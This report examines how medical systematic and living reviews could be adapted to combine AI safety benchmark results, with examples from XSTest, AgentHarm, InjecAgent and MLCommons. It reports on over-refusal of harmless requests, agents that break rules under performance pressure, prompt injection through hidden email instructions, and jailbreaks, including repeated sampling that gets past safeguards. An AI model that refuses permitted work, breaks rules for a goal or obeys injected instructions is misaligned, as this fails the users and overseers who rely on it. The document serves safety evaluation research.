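# Living evidence syntheses of AI safety benchmarks

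## Safety benchmarks and systematic reviews: the background

A living evidence synthesis of AI safety benchmarks is a review that collects the published safety scores of AI models by a fixed method, assesses how reliable each score is, combines scores where that makes sense, and repeats the process as new results appear. It draws on two practices that developed separately. Computer scientists compare systems using benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run in the same way, and have built many for safety in recent years. Medical researchers have used systematic reviews since the 1980s to find out what a whole body of trials shows.

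In this report, a safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, meant to show how a model behaves where harm is possible. Most of the models tested are large language models, which write text in reply to text. Some are agents, which are language models with access to tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, publishes testing software in which every test has a dataset of prompts, a component that gets an output from the model, and a scorer that evaluates it. The scorer, or judge, can be a person, a simple rule or another model.

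### One item, from prompt to score

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for models that refuse too much. It contains 250 harmless questions worded like dangerous requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", where "kill" means to stop a running program. It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, such as a question about killing a person, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless questions.

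The model receives the prompt and produces an output. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) shows how three differently trained versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, responded to a question about killing a Python process. One gave an apology and declined to help with "illegal or harmful activities". Another identified it as a programming question and pointed to the "kill" command and the number that identifies the process. The third responded that killing a Python process was generally not recommended and suggested restarting the process or the computer.

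The advice to restart is hard for the judge to classify. Röttger and colleagues sorted outputs by hand into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and they counted an output that only offers alternatives as a full refusal. A crude program that looks for openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" would count the same output as an answer.

The verdicts are then combined into a score. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the open model Olmo-3-7B-Base answered the Python question eight times, and an automated judge, WildGuard, found no refusals, so the score was zero out of eight. The score for a whole benchmark is the same kind of share, calculated over all its items. For example, the largest Llama 2 chat model, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the 250 harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. A benchmark result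 is one such score, for one model version on one benchmark under one stated set-up, and a synthesis combines these results.

The set-up includes the judge, and the choice of judge affects the measured refusal rate. Röttger and colleagues had three judges assess the same Llama 2 outputs. Human readers found full or partial refusal in 59.6% of them, a program that looks for set phrases in 48.4%, and GPT-4 in 36%. The program also misclassified a GPT-4 answer about disposing of a dead hamster because it opened with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". All three judges ranked the five tested models and set-ups in the same order, so any of them could be used to find which model refuses most, but their estimates of how often a customer will meet a refusal differ considerably.

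### Kinds of safety test

Refusal tests pose plainly harmful requests and count how often the model declines. XSTest's harmless questions measure over-refusal, the rejection of requests that a model ought to fulfil. Tests of jailbreak resistance wrap a harmful request in wording designed to get round the model's safety training. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists vulnerability to such attacks among the main security problems of language models. In a prompt-injection test, the attack is in material the model reads for an innocent user, such as a web page or an email with hidden instructions. Tests of agent misbehaviour give a model tools and a task and check whether its actions do harm, either because a user asked for harm or because the agent broke a rule while pursuing a legitimate goal.

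The usual measure for jailbreaks and prompt injection is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that the scoring rule counts as producing the unwanted behaviour.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that models with higher refusal scores tended to do worse on over-refusal. The same pattern had appeared earlier in XSTest, where Llama 2 fully complied with none of the 200 unsafe requests but refused many of the harmless ones, while the small Mistral model answered nearly every harmless question but also complied with most of the unsafe requests.

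All of these scores are also indirect measures of safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusal rates are not real-world outcomes, and that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

### A decision with too many scores

Suppose a company wants an agent to handle its customers' email, and someone there has to say whether a given model is safe enough for the job. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a close relative of this problem, a developer who chooses among models by a single safety score. They compared 18 models on three benchmarks. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. InjecAgent plants hostile instructions in what the agent reads. R-Judge shows the model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Four of the 18 models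 are enough to show the difficulty (scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer):

| Model | AgentHarm: leaves harmful tasks undone | InjecAgent: resists planted instructions | R-Judge: recognises harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranks first of the 18 models on AgentHarm and last on this R-Judge measure. Wang and colleagues note that the benchmarks target different behaviours, so the disagreement does not make any of them invalid. The choice of benchmark still matters a great deal. An email agent reads strangers' messages all day, so the company probably most needs a model that resists planted instructions. If the company had picked the top model on AgentHarm, it would have bought the second-worst of the 18 at resisting them.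 The AgentHarm score also measures how much of the harmful task the agent completed and ignores whether it refused, so a model too weak to finish gets the same credit as one that declines.

Safety benchmarks can give inconsistent results even for newer models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same low harmful score, 0.06, on AgentHarm. On ODCV-Bench, which measures how often agents violate ethical, legal or safety constraints under pressure to meet a performance target, the rates were 12% for Claude and 45% for Gemini.

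The same kind of test can produce different results for the same model. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known agent-hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. When the agency's AI centre tried new attacks developed for the upgraded model, they succeeded far more often.

The company could ask an expert to read the literature and write a summary. But the expert would have to leave out most of the scores, and nobody else could tell whether the omitted scores contradicted the summary.

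### Why medicine turned to systematic reviews

Medicine long relied on narrative reviews, whose authors need not follow a structured method. *Narrative Reviews in Contemporary Medical Literature* reports that they are still the most common type of review article in peer-reviewed medical journals. Their weakness became hard to ignore in the early 1990s, when researchers compared medical textbooks with the trials that had been available to the textbooks' authors. The textbooks had overlooked strong evidence that some heart attack treatments saved lives and others killed patients.

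Clarke, Brice and Chalmers (2014), in *Accumulating Research*, collected 50 reports that reconstruct what doctors could have known, and when, by recalculating the combined result after each new trial. The best-known case is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. By 1973, combining the results of eight trials with 2,432 patients would have shown that the drug cut the odds of death after a heart attack by about a quarter. By 1988, researchers had run 25 more trials with 34,542 patients, which barely changed the estimate. Clarke and colleagues also cite research on sudden infant death, where properly reviewing the studies as they accumulated would have revealed the danger of putting babies to sleep on their fronts at least a decade earlier and could have prevented tens of thousands of deaths.

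These reconstructions rely partly on hindsight. Clarke and colleagues warn that early trials tend to overstate a treatment's effect, so a reviewer who stopped at the first convincing pooled result would sometimes be wrong. Pooling also cannot make up for too little evidence. Sixteen small trials over 23 years left it unclear whether steroids helped people with head injuries, until one very large trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. The cases do support looking at all the existing evidence before drawing a conclusion or starting another study.

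A systematic review is an attempt to do that in a way others can check. The standard definition, quoted in *Establishing a new journal for systematic review products*, calls for "a clearly formulated question" and for "systematic and explicit methods". With streptokinase as the example, the work runs in this order:

1. The reviewers state a question they can answer, such as whether streptokinase after a heart attack reduces deaths compared with treatment without it.
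2. They write a protocol, which fixes the rules for everything that follows before the results can influence those rules.
3. They search databases, trial registers and reference lists for every study that might bear on the question.
4. They select studies by the protocol's criteria and note why they excluded the rest. Two people often do this separately and then compare.
5. From each study they extract the same facts: who took part, what treatment they received, how many died.
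6. They appraise each study's risk of bias, the likelihood that its result is systematically wrong because of how researchers produced, judged or reported it.
7. Where the studies are similar enough, they combine the results, usually in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average. Where the studies are too different, they compare them without one.
8. They draw a conclusion and grade its certainty.

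Grading the certainty of the evidence can change what readers conclude from a review. *When and how to update systematic reviews* (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of iron supplements in places with malaria. A review by Cochrane, the largest producer of systematic reviews, had found no significant difference between iron and placebo, which left open whether the trials were too weak to detect one. After the reviewers graded the evidence, they could conclude with high certainty in an update that iron does not cause extra malaria.

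Each of these steps takes judgement, but reviewers record their judgements, so a critic who disagrees with one exclusion or rating can redo the review without it.

### What "living" adds

A systematic review covers only the studies available at its last search, and a study published a week later may overturn its conclusions. Hassan, Tariq and colleagues (2026) note in *The case for transitioning to living systematic reviews* that more than a year often passes between the first search and publication. Most reviews are never updated. Cochrane once intended to keep all of its reviews current, but with more than 6,000 published, it scaled back, first to an update every two years and later to updates based on need and priority.

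A living review keeps the search running and adds new evidence as it arrives. *Living Systematic Reviews* (Elliott, Turner and colleagues, 2014) proposed the approach to narrow the gap between evidence and practice. Living reviews are expensive, and they must let readers trace what changed between versions. *Methods and guidance on conducting, reporting, publishing and appraising living systematic reviews* (Iannizzi, Akl and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends them mainly for high-priority topics with substantial uncertainty and frequent publications.

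Safety benchmarks seem to fit that description well. The comparison by Wang and colleagues came out in July 2026 and covers models from 2024 and 2025. A review that took another year to include it would describe models that many users had already stopped using.

### Three differences from clinical trials

Methods from medicine do not transfer unchanged, and three differences come up again and again.

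Streptokinase was the same drug in 1988 as in 1973, but an AI model can change or disappear after it is tested. Llama 2 changed within a few months. After Röttger and colleagues circulated a first version of their paper, Meta dropped the model's standing instructions, and full refusals of harmless questions fell from 38% to 14%, although the model's name and trained weights had not changed. When a model runs only on a company's servers, outsiders may not notice a change. GPT-4 gave Röttger and colleagues slightly different answers to the same prompts under the same settings, and Wang and colleagues warn that nobody can fully determine which version such a service delivers. Once a company withdraws a model of this kind, its old scores can no longer be checked.

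AI developers test their own models, much as drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs. But medicine has public registers where researchers can enter a trial before it begins, so others can tell when a registered trial's results are missing. An AI developer can test a model privately, retrain it, test it again and then choose which scores to publish. Desai and colleagues found that recent commercial releases often reported only one bias benchmark, accuracy on a question set called BBQ, and that models' rankings on it followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. Because developers can choose what to report, first-party results, which come from the model's developer, are distinguished from third-party results, which come from anyone else. Government testing does not necessarily fill the gap. The US federal testing framework is voluntary, and according to The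 Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials have declined to hand over key documents about it.

Anyone with access can rerun a safety benchmark, and this is the one difference from clinical trials that clearly favours the reviewer. The streptokinase trials after 1973 took fifteen years. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on a high-end chip for all 56 benchmarks, which would take a single chip roughly six weeks. Wang and four colleagues, none with institutional backing, reran four benchmarks with the official code. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page gives one-line commands that start a complete prompt-injection test. A reviewer who doubts a published score, or finds none, can therefore often produce one.

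However, a rerun becomes less reliable the more its set-up differs from the original. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks. It was 0.25 on four others where the judge required exact wording, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both datasets.

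Outside testing also depends on access. Anyone who pays can usually test a model once it is on sale, but before release the developer decides who can test it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reported that key AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. A day later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing for the second time in a month.

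## What existing catalogues and reviews have established

Several teams have already examined large numbers of safety benchmarks, and most call the result a review or a survey. Those terms cover three kinds of work. A catalogue lists benchmarks with descriptive fields, such as language, size and licence, without drawing conclusions from their results. A review of benchmark methods examines how researchers build benchmarks and what conclusions the scores could support. A synthesis of results uses the scores to work out what they jointly show about the models.

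The company that wants an agent for its customers' email could use a catalogue to find prompt-injection benchmarks and a methods review to decide how far to trust them. But it would need a synthesis to learn which models resist injection and how certain those findings are.

### Mostly catalogues and methods reviews

The best-documented catalogue is *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), which lists 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. It records 23 pieces of information about each dataset, including how it was created, what an entry looks like and where to download it. The team calls this a systematic review, and it has a written inclusion rule and a public record of exclusions. However, it reviews only the datasets and does not collect models' scores on them. The team also chose not to judge the datasets' quality, because a dataset's usefulness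 depends on what it is used for.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. Unusually, it has a second sheet with one row per metric, which records what the metric measures, how to calculate it and how it departs from the standard definition. This detail brings it closer to a methods review.

In a full methods review, Yu and colleagues coded 210 benchmarks for the kinds of risk they cover, how they turn behaviour into numbers, and the link between those numbers and real harm. *BetterBench* (2024) is more of an appraisal tool. It scores 24 benchmarks against 46 quality criteria drawn from expert interviews and the literature. It covers AI benchmarks in general, with safety as one category among several.

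Ulurmak and Kurban's *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is the closest thing to a medical systematic review. They followed PRISMA, the standard for reporting such reviews. Their searches returned 2,734 records, including 527 duplicates. They screened the remaining 2,207, assessed 389 studies in full and excluded 16 of those, which left 373. From each study they extracted the metrics, main finding and stated limitations, and they rated how much confidence the study deserved.

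However, most of the studies Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed are about measurement, for instance whether test items have leaked into training data, whether AI judges favour their own outputs, and whether models learn to game their rewards. They did not pool the results because the studies used incompatible benchmarks, attacks and judges, and they kept a small audit of ten models separate from the review. The review therefore explains a lot about why scores can mislead but offers little evidence about which model is safer.

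Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) summarise models' results in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, a narrative review of 43 papers on safety in languages other than English. They also found that papers name and define safety categories so differently that merging their datasets is difficult.

### Finding the benchmarks

Yu and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, using a query that anyone can rerun. It searches titles and abstracts for the word "benchmark" together with at least one of a dozen terms such as "safety", "fairness" or "adversarial". None of the terms refers to jailbreaks, toxicity or refusal, so the query finds a benchmark on one of those subjects only if its title or abstract also uses a listed term.

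Yu and colleagues coded benchmarks in batches until new batches stopped revealing new patterns, which happened after about 160. They then coded 50 more to make sure, bringing the total to 210. Another team using the same query could therefore end up with a different set.

Röttger and colleagues rejected a keyword search because combinations of words like "language model", "safety" and "dataset" returned thousands of hits on Google Scholar and still missed relevant datasets on toxicity or bias that were not described with the word "safety". They started instead with 44 datasets they already knew, put the list online in January 2024 and asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, which brought in 51 more. They found another 49 by following the references in the papers behind those 95. Other researchers can repeat the reference search but not the call for suggestions. The method probably also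 favours work already known in the team's own research community.

The other searches also have problems. Solanke states neither a search nor an inclusion rule, so readers can't tell why a benchmark is missing. Ulurmak and Kurban put their exact queries in a supplement but offer the protocol only on request. Two subscription databases, Scopus and Web of Science, supplied 2,497 of their raw records. If the total of 2,734 includes these, all the other sources together supplied fewer than 250, which is surprisingly few for a group that includes arXiv and Semantic Scholar. Krasnodębska and colleagues got about 2,500 hits from Google Scholar and stopped at the tenth page, after two consecutive pages without a relevant paper. At Google's usual ten results per page, they looked at roughly the first hundred.

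The lists differ in large part because they have different scopes. Röttger and colleagues accept only text datasets that suit chat models. Their website, *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety*, includes MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that test whether agents behave ethically, but not AgentHarm, InjecAgent or AgentDojo. The email company would not find a test there in which an agent reads a message containing malicious instructions. Yu and colleagues include benchmarks for systems other than language models, such as MEDFAIR, a fairness benchmark for medical AI.

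Solanke's catalogue seems to overlap heavily with SafetyPrompts for benchmarks from before 2025. Of eleven such benchmarks in Solanke's discussion of metrics, nine are also on SafetyPrompts. The other two, SimpleQA and MiniCheck, test factual accuracy. Röttger and colleagues leave benchmarks of this kind out of SafetyPrompts unless the falsehoods they test for bear directly on safety.

Matching the lists by name would be risky, because one of those nine benchmarks is an unrelated Chinese test from 2023 that is also called SafetyPrompts, like Röttger's catalogue. The lists also count in different units. On Röttger's site, a single paper about safety training for Llama models accounts for six datasets, while Krasnodębska and colleagues count papers, so the counts of 144, 195 and 210 can't meaningfully be added together. Agreement between the reviews isn't independent confirmation either, because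 Krasnodębska and colleagues took 19 of their candidate papers directly from SafetyPrompts.

### Who did the coding

Sorting benchmarks into categories takes judgement, so reviewers usually have two people code each item separately and report how often they agree. In the SafetyPrompts review by Röttger and colleagues, two authors looked at every candidate. Yu and colleagues began with two authors coding ten items each and comparing their answers. They then divided the benchmarks among all five authors, had a second author check each assignment and settled disagreements by discussion. Neither review gives an agreement figure, and Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat their exact counts as indicative.

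Checking someone else's answer is a weaker test than coding from scratch, because checkers tend to accept the answer they are shown. Li and colleagues report that three language models left 99.1% of one author's codings unchallenged. They acknowledge the weakness of this check and say the figure does not measure agreement between human coders and probably overstates reliability.

The remaining efforts did less checking. Krasnodębska and colleagues assigned each paper to one researcher and had a second person repeat the work for two of the 43. Ulurmak and Kurban leave independent duplicate screening to future updates, so the selection of their 373 studies may depend on one reader's judgement of borderline abstracts. Solanke worked alone and used a "master prompt" for extracting the data, which suggests that a language model filled in at least some fields. Solanke describes no check against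 human coding.

How much room coders have to disagree depends on the field they are coding. They can hardly disagree about whether a dataset is only in English, and the two catalogues have similar shares of English-only entries, at 113 of 144 datasets (78%) in SafetyPrompts and 165 of 195 benchmarks (85%) in AISafetyBenchExplorer. There is much more room for disagreement about Solanke's rating of a benchmark as "medium complexity", or Yu and colleagues' judgement that a risk is well understood.

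### What developers test before release

Röttger and colleagues also looked at which datasets developers use. They took the top 50 entries as of 25 July 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. These entries corresponded to 29 model releases, and the team read the technical report, blog post or model card for each release.

Sixteen of the 29 releases came with at least one numerical safety result. The other 13 included GPT-4o, the strongest model on the leaderboard at the time. Eleven of the 16 relied at least partly on undisclosed private data, and three (Llama 3, Qwen 2 and Phi 3) relied on private data alone. Across all 29 releases, developers used 14 open safety datasets, six of them only once. They reported results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, for eight releases and on the bias test BBQ for six.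 They used no other open dataset for more than three.

Developers' own reports allow only limited comparisons between models. Among models released in 2024, at most eight could be compared on any one open dataset. That dataset was TruthfulQA, which developers often present as a test of ability. Broader test suites also overlapped little. Nine popular suites included 26 open safety datasets between them, and 17 of those appeared in only one suite.

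The figures are more than two years old and cover only what developers published at release. Reporting may have improved since, but Desai and colleagues found much the same reliance on BBQ in commercial releases in 2026, so at least that practice seems to have continued.

### How the benchmarks keep score

Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks with a risk-management scheme based on whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. They classed 170 benchmarks (81%) as covering risks that people are both aware of and understand. These use fixed inputs, such as a known collection of jailbreaks, to test for familiar problems. Another 33 test for new forms of an anticipated problem, for example with software that keeps altering prompts until one gets past the model's defences. Five cover failures that researchers have documented elsewhere but seldom treat as safety issues,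 such as a model performing worse on data unlike its training data. Only two were designed in a way that could reveal risks nobody had foreseen.

They also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79%, mainly or only report the share of passes and failures. Such a score gives a mildly rude answer and a dangerous one the same weight if both count as failures. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. 143 benchmarks test only single exchanges, although an email agent might make dozens of connected decisions before anyone checks its work.

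The percentages may not be exact. Coding until no new patterns appear is a good way to find out what kinds of benchmark exist, but it does not guarantee that the sample has them in the right proportions. Some benchmarks may also have been misclassified. But even if one in five of the 166 pass-or-fail benchmarks were, the rest would still make up 63% of the sample. The claim that most safety benchmarks use pass-or-fail scoring looks sound, even if the true share is not exactly 79%.

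Reviewers should not automatically combine pass rates, even though they are all percentages, because benchmarks can use the same metric name for different measures. In Solanke's audit of metric names, three benchmarks report a "safety score". In NESSiE, it is the share of cases in which a model withholds information it was told not to reveal. In CASTLE, it is an equally weighted average of several aspects of safety for individual students. In MedSafetyBench, it is a weighted score for medical safety.

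A high refusal rate is a good result on the Chinese SafetyPrompts benchmark, where the requests are harmful, but a bad one on OR-Bench, where they are harmless. Benchmarks also calculate attack success rate differently. Some count every successful attack, others count several successes with the same strategy only once, and others grade the successes by severity. A table that listed all these numbers under "attack success rate" would be comparing different things.

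Solanke also describes the reverse problem, in which several names refer to nearly the same measurement. NESSiE gives each model matched pairs of tasks. In one task, the model should withhold a piece of information, and in the other, it should provide it to someone with permission. NESSiE then reports a safe score, a helpful score and a combined score for getting both tasks right. All three come from the same keyword matching on the same cases, so a reviewer who entered them as three findings would count one experiment three times. The combined score is still useful because a model that always refuses can get a perfect safe score but fails every pair.

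These are selected examples, and Solanke acknowledges that the catalogue has not yet been used for a full count of metric names that are reused with different definitions. The audit therefore shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Even so, a reviewer cannot rely on a metric's name and has to extract the judge, the denominator and the definition of success along with every score.

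### Catalogues that call themselves living

The published version of *SafetyPrompts* promises continuous updates to its website, a self-described living catalogue. The list did grow at first, from 44 datasets in January 2024 to 149 by 4 April 2025, and entries show the date Röttger added them. But a mirror of the site from November 2025 still dated the list 4 April, and only three of its 149 datasets were from 2025. The mirror may have lagged behind the original, so this does not prove that updates had stopped, but there is no sign that they continued.

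The BetterBench website also calls itself a "living database". It invites suggestions for new benchmarks and says updates will follow over time, but sets no schedule. Krasnodębska and colleagues put their data in an online dashboard that allows continuous updates, but they do not commit anyone to making them. In all three cases, "living" describes an intention to update. A living review in the medical sense needs someone to search at stated intervals and record the date of each search, even when it finds nothing. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether there was nothing new to find or the searches had stopped.

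The benchmarks themselves have a similar problem. Solanke reports that 137 of the 195 benchmarks (70%) have stale GitHub repositories and 96 have stale datasets on Hugging Face. But the paper does not define "stale", and an unchanged dataset is not necessarily a bad one, because the questions have to stay the same for scores from different years to be comparable. Neglect does more damage when the software no longer runs or nobody tests new models on the benchmark.

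ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a newsletter article that followed up on three Chinese safety benchmarks, found that the team behind SuperCLUE-Safety had posted nothing about it since its release in September 2023, though they posted updates about their other benchmarks at least weekly. A synthesis that depended on the SuperCLUE-Safety leaderboard would soon have lacked results for current models.

### Did benchmark-making slow down after 2023?

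Anyone planning a living synthesis needs to know how quickly new benchmarks appear, but the published counts conflict. Solanke found 57 benchmarks from 2023, four times as many as the year before, followed by an 18% fall in 2024 and a steeper one in 2025. Solanke interprets this as a shift from expansion to consolidation. Li and colleagues' catalogue of 40 agent benchmarks suggests the opposite trend, with two benchmarks in 2023 and the fastest growth in 2025.

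SafetyPrompts is a useful third comparison. In the table, Solanke's figures for years other than 2023 are calculated from the percentages in the paper, and the last column is a count of the dates on the website.

| Year | Solanke | Röttger and colleagues, paper | Röttger's website, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| 2023 | 57 | 43 | 41 |
| 2024 | about 47 | 59 | 63 |
| 2025 | fewer than 40 | not covered | 3 |

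The catalogues disagree about 2024, when the yearly count falls in one and rises in the other. Differences in dating could account for this. Röttger's website dates XSTest to June 2024, around the time of its conference publication, although a first version circulated in 2023. It also dates the benchmarks RuLES and HEx-PHI to 2024, while Solanke's references date both to 2023. If nine of the 59 datasets that the SafetyPrompts paper dates to 2024 were moved to 2023, its rise from 43 to 59 would become a fall from 52 to 50. Redating the one paper with six datasets would account for six of those nine.

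For 2025, gaps in the search are a more likely explanation. New benchmarks have few citations and take time to reach any list. In an extreme example, Röttger's website has only three entries for 2025 because its list ends in April. Solanke's catalogue was also still growing. A November 2025 audit covered 176 benchmarks, and the 2026 version has 195.

Searches for agent benchmarks found far more of them than a general catalogue would suggest. Li and colleagues ran one such search between January and March 2026. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports another, for benchmarks that test the security or safety of agents with tools. It started with 301 benchmark papers and kept 80, twice as many as Li and colleagues. Solanke's total for 2025 allows for fewer than 40 benchmarks of every kind, from bias to medical advice to agents, so the catalogue seems likely to have missed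 many of the new agent tests.

Researchers may have published fewer chat benchmarks after 2023 because they moved on to agents, which would explain part of the conflict and make each trend correct for its own subject. Yu and colleagues' sample cannot show whether this happened, because they stopped collecting when they had seen enough variety. Testing it properly would require running the same query for each year, waiting long enough for the latest year to be indexed, and dating every benchmark by its first public version. Until someone does that, the growth in agent benchmarks is better supported than the general slowdown, and a team planning a living synthesis should expect its workload to increase.

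### No living synthesis so far

None of these products meets the definition of a living evidence synthesis. SafetyPrompts came closest to continual searching, but it does not combine results. EvalSafetyGap has the procedure of a systematic review, but its search is closed. When Ulurmak and Kurban looked again on 19 June 2026, they found 11 more relevant records, which they documented separately from the 373. They describe how future updates could extend the review, but set no date or trigger for one.

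It is fairly likely that nobody has yet published a living synthesis of AI safety benchmark results, though one could exist that none of these authors knew about. A single arXiv query in December 2026 found none. The top result was EvalSafetyGap, and the others included Liu and colleagues' survey of how researchers evaluate the safety of language models. The query did not cover PubMed, the main medical database, or news sites, where a government institute might announce a project that has no paper yet. Li and colleagues add a little support, having compared their work with seven related surveys and found that none included an empirical check across benchmarks.

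## The review question and the unit of evidence

A synthesis starts from a question that benchmark results must be able to answer. Suppose someone at the company that wants an email agent asks whether Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, is safe against misuse. Misuse could mean that an employee asks the agent to write a scam email, or that a stranger's message takes control of the agent. "Safe" could mean that attacks never work, or that they work less often than on a rival model. Two reviewers who interpret the question differently could collect entirely different scores and both believe they had answered it.

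### Four fields from medicine

Medical reviewers usually write their question in four fields: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. Benchmarks can use the same format with different contents.

| Field | Streptokinase review | Benchmark review | The email company's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | People who have had a heart attack | Model version and safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's safeguards on |
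| Intervention | Streptokinase | Test conditions and number of attempts | Emails with hidden instructions, ten per attacker |
| Comparator | Treatment without it | Another model or a threshold | At most 1% of attackers succeed |
| Outcome | Death | Behaviour and judge | The agent sends out customer data, according to the log of sent mail |

The company wants to know whether at most 1% of attackers can get customer data out of an agent that runs Claude Opus 4.8 with its safeguards on, if each attacker sends ten emails with hidden instructions. The company chose the number of emails and the 1% threshold itself, because benchmark results can't determine them.

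Each field can change the answer a great deal. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, 31.5% of attempts to hijack it succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. It also reports that all 200 attempts against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards.

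The medical format doesn't fit benchmarks perfectly. A streptokinase trial samples patients, so the population field also describes the sample. A benchmark tests one model on a sample of prompts, so the review question must also state which inputs those prompts represent. In the company's case, those inputs are the emails that real attackers would send.

### What an attack success rate estimates

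An estimand is the exact quantity a result estimates. For a benchmark, defining it means specifying the model, the set-up, the behaviour and the population of inputs. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to attack success rates in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They define the estimand by a rule for what counts as success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The judge stands in for the rule, and the benchmark's prompts are a sample of the goals.

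Two rates are comparable only if their estimands are comparable and each test measures its estimand properly. Chouldechova and colleagues found comparisons in published jailbreak research that have the same flaw as comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack. For their own attack, they generated 392 responses to each prompt, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one. For GCG, they generated only one response per prompt. The 89% therefore estimates how often the best of 392 attempts succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single attempt does.

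Repeating a prompt can make at least one success much more likely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1% and k at 392, this is 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat, without any jailbreak, 160 prompts from a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, who had reported a 31% success rate for one attempt at these prompts. With 50 responses per prompt and a high randomness setting, at least one response was judged a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone seems to come close to the best jailbreak.

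A reviewer can't calculate the success rate over many attempts from the one-attempt rate alone. For example, attacks on two models might each succeed on 20% of single attempts. On the first model, every prompt has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt. On the second, a fifth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do. With ten attempts per prompt, at least one attempt would succeed for 89% of prompts on the first model and still only 20% on the second.

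Real results also vary by scenario. If every scenario in the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6 had carried the same 17.8% risk on each of 200 independent attempts, at least one attempt would have succeeded in practically every scenario. VentureBeat reports a rate of 78.6% for 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards.

The same harmful prompts can also represent either people who simply ask or people who use a published jailbreak technique, depending on how the prompts are worded. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 264 harmful prompts, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The models responded unsafely to the plain prompts 11.08% of the time and to the rewritten ones 18.65% of the time.

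Maple and colleagues call the difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. This average describes the individual models poorly, so a company choosing one model needs that model's own result. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight models count equally, the mean for the five larger ones must have been close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, perhaps because the form of a jailbreak itself triggered refusals.

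### Why the unit is the result

Medical reviewers count trials rather than articles, because one trial can lead to several articles. A benchmark review needs a smaller unit, the single benchmark result. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, for example, gives separate prompt injection rates for each surface the model works on, each number of attempts and each safeguard setting. If reviewers treated the report as one unit, they would have to pick one of those rates or average them, and it would be unclear what the average estimated.

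The benchmark is also too large a unit, because it covers many models and changes over time. MLCommons, an industry consortium, introduced the resilience gap in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. For version 0.7 it developed a classification of attacks but did not release a benchmark, and for version 1.0 it adopted a new procedure for selecting models and prompts. A reviewer who records only "MLCommons jailbreak score" can't tell which version of the test produced the score. Recording "version 1.0" isn't enough either, since Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks for that version but left one out of the figures because of a problem with the automated judge.

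Reviewers should enter component scores rather than averages. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports a mean over three harmfulness benchmarks and warns that its script averages whichever scores are present. A mean over two benchmarks could therefore appear under the same name as a mean over three.

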